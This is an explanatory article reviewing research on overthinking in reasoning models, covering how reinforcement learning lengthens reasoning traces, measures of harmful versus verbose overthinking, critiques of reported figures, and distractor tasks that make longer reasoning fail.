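# Overthinking in Reasoning Models: When Longer Reasoning Causes Errors and Social Bias

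## How reasoning models work and what counts as overthinking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of steps before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell all work this way. The steps greatly improve results in mathematics and programming, but they also make answers slower and more expensive, and in a number of experiments they have made answers worse. Researchers call this last effect overthinking, although the word first had a narrower meaning. Some have also asked whether long reasoning makes answers depend more on stereotypes about sex, race or other social groups. Judging the evidence on either point requires knowing how these models come to reason at such length and what each experiment compared.

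### Chain of thought and the training that lengthens it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that writes down an intermediate result while solving an arithmetic problem can therefore use that result in the tokens that follow, whereas a model that must answer at once has only the question to work from. Chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers introduced in 2022, uses this. The user shows the model a few worked examples or adds "Let's think step by step", and the model writes intermediate steps and gets more problems right.

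Prompting relies on abilities the model already has, whereas reasoning models are trained further through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates outputs, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero on mathematics problems with definite results, code that must pass a set of tests, and logic puzzles, all of which have answers a program can check. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. It did not take into account the content or number of the reasoning steps.

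For each question, the algorithm draws 16 outputs. It scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the score applies to the whole output, every step in a successful reasoning trace (the text from the first word of reasoning to the final answer) becomes more likely, whether or not the answer needed it.

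During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew longer on average. Its reasoning traces began to include checks, second attempts and changes of method, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek's engineers had not explicitly taught any of this, but late in training they doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point. This is decent evidence that longer reasoning helped on hard mathematics on average, but not that each added step helped.

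A smaller model can learn the same habit by imitation. In distillation, a large teacher model writes reasoning traces, and developers train a small student model to reproduce them. DeepSeek made several such students, which outscored the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team added a second phase, in which the student writes its own outputs and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The team estimated that this approach took a tenth of the computing time that its full four-stage training would have needed.

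Some small reasoning models do not reliably stop reasoning and give an answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning until they ran out of space, without ever answering. Getting usable scores required a cap of 32,000 tokens. The report suggests that the smallest models may not have had reinforcement learning from their own outputs, but it offers no definitive explanation.

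### One long trace or several in parallel

A model can use more computation on a question by extending a single trace, or by producing several independent traces and taking the answer that most of them reach. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% accuracy with a single trace, which rose to 86.7% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over 16 traces.

Parallel sampling and longer reasoning fail in different ways. Parallel traces are independent, so an error in one affects only one vote out of 16, and the vote goes wrong only if many traces reach the same wrong answer. In a single trace, each step builds on earlier ones, and a late mistake can replace a correct result with no other traces to outvote it. Overthinking is a problem within a single trace, so a gain from voting does not show whether a longer trace would have helped, even though both methods use more compute. Commercial products can make this distinction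 less clear. For instance, OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that aggregates additional model work into one answer. Users set it independently of the effort level, so a fair test of effort has to hold the mode fixed.

### Budgets and switches

The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that a user requests or allows. The crudest way to set it is to cut the reasoning off. With Qwen3, the software stops the reasoning at the user's limit and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must now give its solution. The model then answers from the reasoning it has written so far. The Qwen team did not train the model to answer from partial reasoning; the ability appeared after the model had learned to answer both with and without reasoning.

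According to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide, a cap on total output stops generation at the limit, but the model doesn't shorten its reasoning to fit, so the user may get a truncated or empty answer. Google recommends lowering the "thinking level" instead.

Levels of this kind are now the usual control. Anthropic's *Effort* guide lists five, from low to max, and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting applies to every token the model produces, including tool calls and the visible reply. A high level doesn't guarantee reasoning on a given request, because the model determines each time whether to reason, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide. The amount of reasoning used can therefore differ a good deal from the amount requested. For Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, Anthropic advises that the top level can lead to overthinking on some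 structured-output or less demanding tasks.

Some models also let the user switch reasoning off. Qwen3 uses the same weights with reasoning on or off. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software switches reasoning off by supplying an empty reasoning block, and the model then responds directly. This option is disappearing from the newest commercial models. Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject requests for no reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text, and Google returns only summaries. Researchers who want to cut off a reasoning trace partway through, or compare a model with and without reasoning, mostly have to use open models or older commercial ones.

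### Two meanings of overthinking

In research on reasoning models, "overthinking" first meant wasteful reasoning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave reasoning models the question in the title of their paper, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, and found that the models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. One response, from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, contained 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution reached the answer, 5, after 39 tokens. Later ones counted objects, subtracted to check, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

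The pattern held on three sets of school and competition mathematics. Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models also produced more solutions per response on easy problems than on hard ones. On a graded set of competition problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. QwQ was still more accurate than the conventional models on that set, scoring 93.0% against 86.8% for the better of the two tested.

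Chen and colleagues' main measure could not have detected a loss of accuracy. For each response that contained a correct solution, they computed the share of tokens used up to the first correct solution. A response that reached the correct answer, 5, and then changed it to 6 would score the same as one of equal length that reached 5 at the same point and kept it.

Work from 2025 onwards turned to this loss of accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a group of studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and falls, and in which wrong answers tend to have longer traces than right ones. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) still uses the older definition, based on length, in which overthinking means generating tokens that bring marginal or no gains. Two papers can therefore both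 report overthinking when one has measured token use and the other has measured error rate.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, supply names that keep these apart. Verbose overthinking is reasoning that continues after the correct answer is available and leaves it unchanged. Harmful overthinking also continues after the correct answer is available, but ends in a wrong one. Take an invented question: pens cost £2 for three, so what do twelve pens cost? A verbose trace might run:

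> Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8. Let me check. £8 for twelve pens is about 67p each, and £2 for three is also about 67p each. I could also double the price of six pens, which is £4, to get £8. The answer is £8.

And a harmful one:

> Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four times £2 is £8. Wait, "£2 for three" may be an offer that applies only once. Then the other nine pens are at full price, say £1 each. The answer is £2 plus £9, which is £11.

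Both traces reach the answer by the second sentence. The reasoning after that is unnecessary in both, but harmful only in the second. To find such cases, researchers cut a trace off at successive points and force the model to answer at each one.

Under this definition, a trace that never contains the right answer is not a case of harmful overthinking, however long it runs. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes one way such traces arise. On hard competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 changed approach more often in their wrong responses than in their correct ones, dropping promising approaches before working them out. The paper calls this underthinking. Although it also produces long, wrong traces, the remedy would be to stay with one approach for longer.

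The definition also counts only the cases where extra reasoning does harm. Rereading the question ruined the second trace above, but on another question it would have caught a real mistake. Counting the harmful cases shows how often a model abandons a right answer. Finding out whether the model would do better with less reasoning overall requires comparing that count with the number of wrong answers the extra steps correct.

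### Four comparisons

Researchers have drawn this comparison in four ways, and a result from one of them does not carry over to the others.

**Comparing long and short traces from one model.** Researchers collect many traces from a model at a single setting and check whether the longer ones are more often wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) did this with 960 traces from a small Nvidia model on AIME problems, 32 for each problem, and found that accuracy fell steadily as length rose. But hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. If a model got 90% of easy problems right in about 2,000 tokens and 20% of hard ones right in about 10,000, accuracy across all its traces would fall sharply with length, even if length made no difference within either group.

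Comparing traces of the same problem removes this confusion but leaves another. Researchers don't set the length of each trace, so an early mistake can cause both the extra steps and the wrong answer. Runaway traces, like those found in small Qwen models, further complicate the comparison because they are long and count as wrong for never reaching an answer. The comparison can therefore show that length is a warning sign of errors, but it is weak evidence that the extra length caused them.

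Some experiments set a high or low reasoning budget and give the model the same questions at each setting, so differences in question difficulty cancel out. This comparison is the closest to an ordinary controlled experiment, and it can show that more reasoning helps or hurts. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which models work as a team on a simulated bomb, one model succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with reasoning off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Although success rose overall, episodes that ended in a wrong action increased from 97 with reasoning off to 109 with the cap, while episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41.

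The design measures the effect of the setting, and different settings shorten reasoning in different ways. A 500-token cap cuts off a longer attempt, whereas a low effort setting may produce a short but complete one. If a low cap leaves some answers empty, the low budget will look bad for a reason unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. And if a model uses about the same number of tokens at two effort levels, equal scores are not evidence about the effect of length. Careful experimenters therefore report the tokens used alongside the level requested.

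Comparing a model such as Qwen3 with reasoning on and off keeps the weights identical, which rules out most differences in training. The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the task. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on and 40.1% with it off. On Arena-Hard, which tests how well responses to general requests match human preferences, it scored 95.6 with reasoning on and 96.1 with it off.

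The two modes share weights, but they differ in more than whether the model reasons first. The Qwen team trained each mode on its own examples and tested them with different sampling settings. For example, a repetition penalty applied to every test with reasoning off, but only to two writing tests with reasoning on. A model with thinking off can also still write out steps in its visible answer. Turning thinking off is also different from setting a reasoning budget of zero. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on images and video, gave several models the prompt for reasoning mode followed by an empty thought. Those models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than with thinking switched off, although they generated no reasoning in either case. An on/off comparison also has only two points, so it cannot show whether accuracy peaks somewhere between them.

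One comparison sets **a reasoning model against an instruction-tuned model** of the same size and family, which its developers trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. It is useful for choosing between the two models, but it is the weakest of the four comparisons as evidence about reasoning, because the models differ in all the training they received after they diverged. DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, covered much more than mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* lists fine-tuning on reasoning and non-reasoning material, a reward for keeping to one language, and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The safety reward was learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

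This matters most for social bias. Safety training can affect how a model answers questions about race or sex, so if a reasoning model gives more or fewer stereotyped answers than its sibling, the cause may be that training rather than the reasoning trace. A third condition helps separate these causes. Caldarella and colleagues tested reasoning models at their usual length, the same models forced to answer at once, and their instruction-tuned siblings. If a reasoning model still differs from its sibling when it writes no reasoning, the trace cannot have caused that difference.

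## Models that reach the right answer and then abandon it

Caldarella and colleagues measured how common harmful overthinking is by making models answer after every line of their reasoning. By their count, models lost a right answer on 4% to 33% of questions, depending on the model and the test. But this method counts lucky guesses as right answers, and in a stricter experiment on mathematics problems the loss was only a few percent.

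### Cutting a trace at every line

The model first writes a complete trace as usual. Software then splits the trace at line breaks and builds a series of prefixes containing no lines, the first line, the first two lines, and so on up to the whole trace. It adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box to the end of each prefix, and the model fills in the box. A separate small model, Qwen3-4B, extracts the answer from the text because reasoning models often don't follow the requested format.

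Suppose the trace has n lines. Write y for the correct answer and aᵢ for the answer the model gives after i lines, so that a₀ is its answer with no reasoning and aₙ is its final answer. The first correct index, τ, is the smallest number of lines after which the model answers correctly:

> τ = min { i : aᵢ = y }

If no prefix gives the correct answer, τ is infinite. A trace counts as harmful overthinking if τ is finite and the final answer is wrong. The harmful overthinking rate H is the share of all questions on which this happens:

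> H = (number of questions with τ < ∞ and aₙ ≠ y) ÷ (number of questions)

In the invented question about twelve pens at £2 for three, the harmful trace had five sentences. If the forced answers after zero to five sentences were £6, £6, £8, £8, £11 and £11, then τ would be 2 and the trace would count towards H. A trace with the answers £8, £11, £11 and £8 would not count, because it ends correctly, even though the model switched to a wrong answer partway through.

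The procedure works for any question with a definite answer, and researchers have also used it in tests of fairness.

### How often the models lost the answer

Caldarella and colleagues used six benchmarks to test five reasoning models that answer questions about images. MathVision, MathVista and MathVerse contain mostly mathematics problems with figures. AI2D has questions about science diagrams, and VMCBench and MMStar have multiple-choice questions about images more generally. The table shows H as a percentage of all questions.

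| Model | VMCBench | MathVision | MathVista | MMStar | MathVerse | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 4.4 | 21.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| MM-Eureka | 9.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 9.2 | 26.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 6.0 |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.8 | 24.7 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| R1-VL | 8.8 | 23.4 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

For every model, H was highest on MathVision, where ordinary accuracy was 26% to 34%, and lowest on AI2D, where ordinary accuracy was above 80%. Many questions needed no written reasoning. VL-Rethinker, for example, scored 82.4% on AI2D when it had to answer immediately and 83.6% after reasoning as usual.

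Reasoning still usually helped. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was more accurate with its usual amount of reasoning than with none, and R1-VL's accuracy on MathVerse doubled, from 26.2% to 52.8%. The one exception was ThinkLite-VL, whose accuracy on VMCBench fell from 75.7% to 75.1%. A model can therefore have a high H and still be more accurate with reasoning than without it.

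The rates were higher still for two models working on text alone, Qwen3 and InternS1. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, H was 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1. On the 2025 AIME it was 33.3% for both. Stopping Qwen3 at its first correct prefix would have raised its AIME score from 58.3% to 91.7%. These AIME figures rest on only 30 problems, but *ThinkBrake* (2025) similarly found that stopping the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking at the right sentence recovered 61% of its failures on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

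In Caldarella and colleagues' results, stopping at the first correct prefix produces the largest gains on the AIME. The largest gain on image questions is 26.3 points, for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision (28.3% to 54.6%). The paper gives lower figures for the largest gain, "up to 21%" in the abstract and 23.3 points, for R1-VL on MathVision, in the text. The 21 matches the average improvement on MathVision in a summary chart, from 32% to 53%. R1-VL's scores, 26.6% and 50.0%, are 23.4 points apart.

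### Ideal stopping and lucky guesses

Caldarella and colleagues measure how much accuracy a model loses by continuing past its first correct prefix. They compare its final accuracy with what it would get by stopping at that prefix, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer. The accuracy gained by stopping there is the same quantity as H.

Under ideal stopping, a model gets a question right whenever any prefix gives the right answer. On some of those questions the full trace also ends correctly, and their share is the model's ordinary accuracy. On the rest the full trace ends wrongly, and their share is H. So:

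> accuracy with ideal stopping = ordinary accuracy + H

For DualMind-VLM on VMCBench, 80.9 + 4.4 = 85.3. The same relationship holds, within rounding, for all 34 combinations of model and benchmark, including the text-only ones. Ideal stopping never does worse than ordinary reasoning, and it does better for any model that sometimes moves from a right answer to a wrong one, including a model that answers at random.

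The main objection to the method is that it can count lucky guesses as abandoned answers. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses afresh at each of ten prefixes has a 94% chance, or 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, of being right at least once, but only a 25% chance of being right on its last guess. H would be 69%, even though the model never knew the answer.

Each real prefix contains all the text of the one before, so the forced answers tend to repeat, and ten prefixes give far fewer than ten independent chances to guess correctly. The 94% is therefore an upper limit on what blind guessing could achieve with ten prefixes. Luck could still account for a good part of H. If it does, H should rise with the number of lines at which a model has to answer, and on AI2D it roughly does. DualMind-VLM averaged 3.7 lines and had an H of 3.9%, while VL-Rethinker averaged 15.0 lines and had an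 H of 7.1%. But H would also rise with the number of lines if longer reasoning really did more damage.

Caldarella and colleagues reply by comparing question formats. If the models were changing their answers at random, they would hit the right one more often when there were only a few options, so multiple-choice questions should show at least as much harmful overthinking as free-form ones. Instead, when a model had reached the right answer at some point, it ended with a wrong one in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form cases.

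This is some evidence against blind guessing, since a model is unlikely to produce the right free-form answer by chance. It is weaker evidence against informed guessing, because free-form answers are often small whole numbers, and a model switching between 5 and 6 will probably give the right one at some prefix.

The two formats also contained different questions, and a difference in difficulty alone could produce the gap. A model can abandon a right answer only on a question it ends up getting wrong, and an easy benchmark has few of those. Dividing H by the share of wrong final answers removes this effect, and the large difference between AI2D and MathVision then disappears. Averaged over the five models, 34% of the wrong answers on AI2D, which is entirely multiple choice, came from traces that had earlier given the right answer. The figure was 31% on MathVision, which is much harder and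 mixes the two formats.

The procedure gives repeatable results. Caldarella and colleagues tested this with VL-Rethinker on MathVision by varying the random seed, the wording of the stopping sentence and the model that reads out the answers. The ranking of questions by τ stayed much the same, though changing the wording affected it most. However, some of that agreement must come from questions the model gets right at every prefix, where chance doesn't affect the result.

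They also looked at what went wrong in 4,842 harmful traces. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the last prefix that gave the right answer with the full trace and labeled the main error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Miscalculation was not the most common error for any model on any benchmark. Logical errors were the most common on MathVerse, reaching 70.9% for R1-VL, and visual errors made up 73.8% of ThinkLite-VL's cases on MathVision. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and ended with five. Another correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although in its explanation the herring increased.

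These examples look like real losses, but the judge had to choose one of the three categories even when a case was ambiguous, and none of them covers a correct guess. If a model guessed correctly and then misread the picture, the judge would record a visual error.

### Restarting from a correct answer

A better test is to return to a point where the model gives the right answer and let it continue several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and forced the model to answer every 512 tokens. If a trace gave a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens, they took the first point where it did so, regardless of how the trace ended. The model then continued four times from each of these 379 points.

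Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points from the starting 100% (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 starting points, and the losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve starting points came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from those points kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% from the others.

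Problem difficulty is unlikely to be the only reason this rate is so much lower than Caldarella and colleagues' figures. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that 3.8% of traces went from right to wrong on OlympiadBench, a harder set on which the same small model got only 48.8% right. How often researchers force an answer probably matters too. In a matched set of 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found five harmful cases when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven when they did so every 256. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer at every line, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 lines. The models and subjects also differed. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested only mathematics, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their low rate may not hold for questions about images.

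They also found that a forced answer can be a poor predictor of the answer the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 of the starting points, they inserted a sentence saying that there had been an error and proposing a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%). A correct forced answer could also mislead, by making a passing guess look like a solution.

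Chance does not explain every case in which a model loses a correct answer. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers at each of several random points in traces from five models. At some later points, correctness fell by more than their model of random variation in the answers predicted. Models much more often repeat a correct answer harmlessly, though. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) found that in 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500, the model reached a correct answer early and gave it at every later check. In half of those traces, it reached that answer within about the first fifth of the trace.

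### Why early stopping did not help

Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule for stopping models before they lose answers by reasoning for too long, and found that it made the traces much shorter but not more reliable. The rule stops a model once its forced answer has stayed the same for K lines in a row, so it does not require knowing the right answer.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Average lines | H (%) |
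|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| K = 5 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| K = 2 | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The rule can fail because a wrong answer can stay the same for as long as a right one. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and the forced answers run 6, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6. The full trace ends correctly, but with K = 2 the rule stops at the third 5, which turns verbose overthinking into harmful overthinking. Brown and colleagues show a real trace like this, where the answer to a pie-chart problem went from 107 degrees to 106 and back to 107. They therefore train a model to stop when its answer has settled, which may be later than the first correct answer.

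The reported rise in H is too large, however. Accuracy plus H is the share of traces that contain a correct prefix, and shortening a trace cannot add a correct prefix. That share was 76.6% without early stopping, yet accuracy and H at K = 5 add up to 82.7%. If the rows describe the same traces, H at K = 5 can be at most 12.3%. The evidence against the rule is therefore the fall in accuracy, which is modest but appears at both settings.

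Caldarella and colleagues also compared VL-Rethinker with DualMind-VLM, whose developers trained it to decide whether a question needs reasoning. DualMind-VLM's traces were less than half as long (11.2 lines against 23.4), but its H was only a little lower (8.6% against 11.1%). The models differ in other ways besides trace length, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Even ideal early stopping would have raised accuracy on Zhou, Rong and Lin's mathematics problems by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. They tried 44 usable stopping rules on the smaller model, and none improved its accuracy while using fewer tokens. Such rules can still be worth using to save computing time.

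### Counting changes in both directions

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that changed from wrong to right (gains) and from right to wrong (losses) as a model's reasoning budget grew. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1, on budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model tried to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the budget ran out, the software forced an answer. The table shows the results for the DeepSeek model on 60 AIME problems.

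| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 87 | 52 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 67 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 11 | 83 |

Zhou, Ling and colleagues conclude that losses overtake gains at about 7,000 tokens for this model and about 5,000 for s1, but the counts cannot support that conclusion. According to the paper, each row covers all the flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. Such a total cannot grow as the starting budget rises, but the losses grow from 38 to 83.

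The counts are also inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Gains minus losses should equal the change in the number of correct answers. From 8,000 tokens onwards, the table has 18 more losses than gains, which would lower accuracy by 30 points on 60 problems, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

The accuracy figures are more reliable. They peak at 12,000 tokens, so gains must have exceeded losses overall until about then. Accuracy then falls by 0.9 points, about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions. These results are good evidence that extra reasoning stops helping, but only slight evidence that it reduces accuracy.

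The best budget depended heavily on difficulty. On MATH-500 it was 1,000 tokens for the easiest of the five levels and 7,500 for the hardest. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that losses overtook gains at about 2,000 tokens on the two easiest levels and 8,000 on the hardest. This is partly because a model that already gets nearly every easy problem right has few wrong answers left to correct, so even a few losses will outnumber the gains. The model also normally finishes an easy problem quickly, so at a high budget much of its reasoning follows an inserted "Wait", and that word may itself lead the model to revise a right answer.

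To check whether the forcing was responsible, Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy was 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000, much the same as with forcing. But these traces come from different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain the fall.

Zhou, Rong and Lin show that such a comparison can be misleading. In their 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces still unfinished at 4,096 tokens had improved by 20.0 points. The average fell because the traces that finished in between were more often correct, and losing them lowered it by 24.4 points.

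The most direct evidence in *When More Thinking Hurts* comes from the researchers' hand reading of 80 randomly chosen AIME traces in which the model went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had correctly reached 220 by 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had said that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In 16 cases the model tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 its reasoning broke down into repetition. Models clearly do reconsider and reject right answers, but the software made them keep reasoning, so these traces can't be used to estimate how often this would happen if the models stopped on their own.

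## Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail: distractors, spurious clues and logic grids

Models can also lose accuracy on some tasks as they reason longer, even when no software forces them to continue. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) named this effect in the title of their paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They found it in simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, in predictions of students' grades and in logic puzzles. Because they designed or picked these tasks to bring out the effect, their results show several ways long reasoning can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

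### Two ways of varying the length

Gema and colleagues tested nine models from the first half of 2025. Three were Claude models from Anthropic, three were from OpenAI's o-series, and three have weights that anyone can download (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

In the controlled setup, the researchers set a reasoning budget for each model. They prompted the Claude and open models with a number of tokens, up to 16,384 for Claude, and a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". For the o-series, they used the built-in low, medium and high levels. They also ran the Claude models with thinking off and gave the open models an empty thought, but they could not turn reasoning off in the o-series. They ran every question three times at each budget. The models wrote more when given larger budgets, though not in proportion.

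An obvious weakness of the controlled prompt is that it told the models "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". Few people would request 16,384 tokens of reasoning to count two pieces of fruit, and a model that obeys has to add unnecessary text. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a third version, which told the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate at counting as the budget rose when the distractors were numbers, so the instruction to use every token cannot fully explain the decline.

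In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and mentioned no budget. The researchers drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Suppose there are N questions, and c(q, r) is 1 if the answer of rank r to question q is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy at rank r is then:

> A(r) = [c(1, r) + c(2, r) + … + c(N, r)] ÷ N

If A(5) is lower than A(1), the longest answers were wrong more often than the shortest answers to the same questions. But confusion may cause both the length and the errors, so a drop in accuracy in the controlled setup is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors.

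### Counting two pieces of fruit

In the simplest task, the model has to count two things. One example in Gema and colleagues' summary begins "You have an apple and an orange", then mentions a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. It ends "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer to every question in the set is 2. Gema and colleagues generated 2,500 questions with one to five numerical distractors like this, and another 2,500 in which the distractors were snippets of Python code that seemed to offer another way of counting.

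Claude Opus 4 got almost all the questions with numerical distractors right when it reasoned little or not at all. In both setups, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With code distractors and a requested budget, its accuracy fell from near 100% to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the steepest fall. In the natural setup with five numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from about 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

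R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better with a little reasoning than with none, then leveled off. For these three open models, the evidence that longer reasoning hurts on these questions comes only from the natural setup, where the models chose how long to reason and their longer answers were worse. The evidence is much stronger for the Claude models, which declined under both designs.

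OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy with numerical distractors. With code distractors, the o-series models improved at higher effort levels. Opus 4 lost accuracy as it reasoned longer, but even then it was more accurate than the o-series models.

One trace from Opus 4 shows how irrelevant numbers can distract a model. The question gives the model a board game and a video game and asks for the total number of games. It adds a 13% probability that they are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them as presents, and a friend's opinion that the number of games is probably even and no more than 38. With thinking off, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote early on that it was overcomplicating the problem and that the total could be 2. It then treated the exact percentages as a hint, searched for a related even number below 38, and settled on 13 × 2 =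 26. Later it returned to the two-game reading and dropped it again. In its visible answer, it argued that the word "calculate" meant it should use the numbers.

This looks like harmful overthinking. In both setups, Gema and colleagues repeatedly saw the model take up the distractors, consider the simple answer, and then return to the distractors. They also noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This works well on most exam problems, where every number usually matters.

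Only some kinds of irrelevant text had this effect. When the researchers replaced the numbers with remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or the philosophical essence of an apple, accuracy stayed near 100% at every length, and the largest fall was about two percentage points. One of these distractors even gave a wrong total, stating that 90% of models agree there are four items. Accuracy also didn't decline on GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts added. Its distractors are easier than the problems themselves, whereas those in the counting task are much harder than the question. Distractors seem to cause harm when they look like inputs to a difficult calculation.

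Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it answered the same counting questions. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The model gave far more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the distraction account, but it doesn't establish whether the extra attention came before the mistake, because a model already set to multiply 13 by 2 will attend to the 13.

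### Famous puzzles with the puzzle removed

Irrelevant numbers may also mislead a model by making an easy question look like a hard one it has seen before. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions in the form of famous paradoxes. One uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance of containing two with the same birthday. The question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, to which the answer is 1. Google DeepMind put a question of this type on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out the use of language models.

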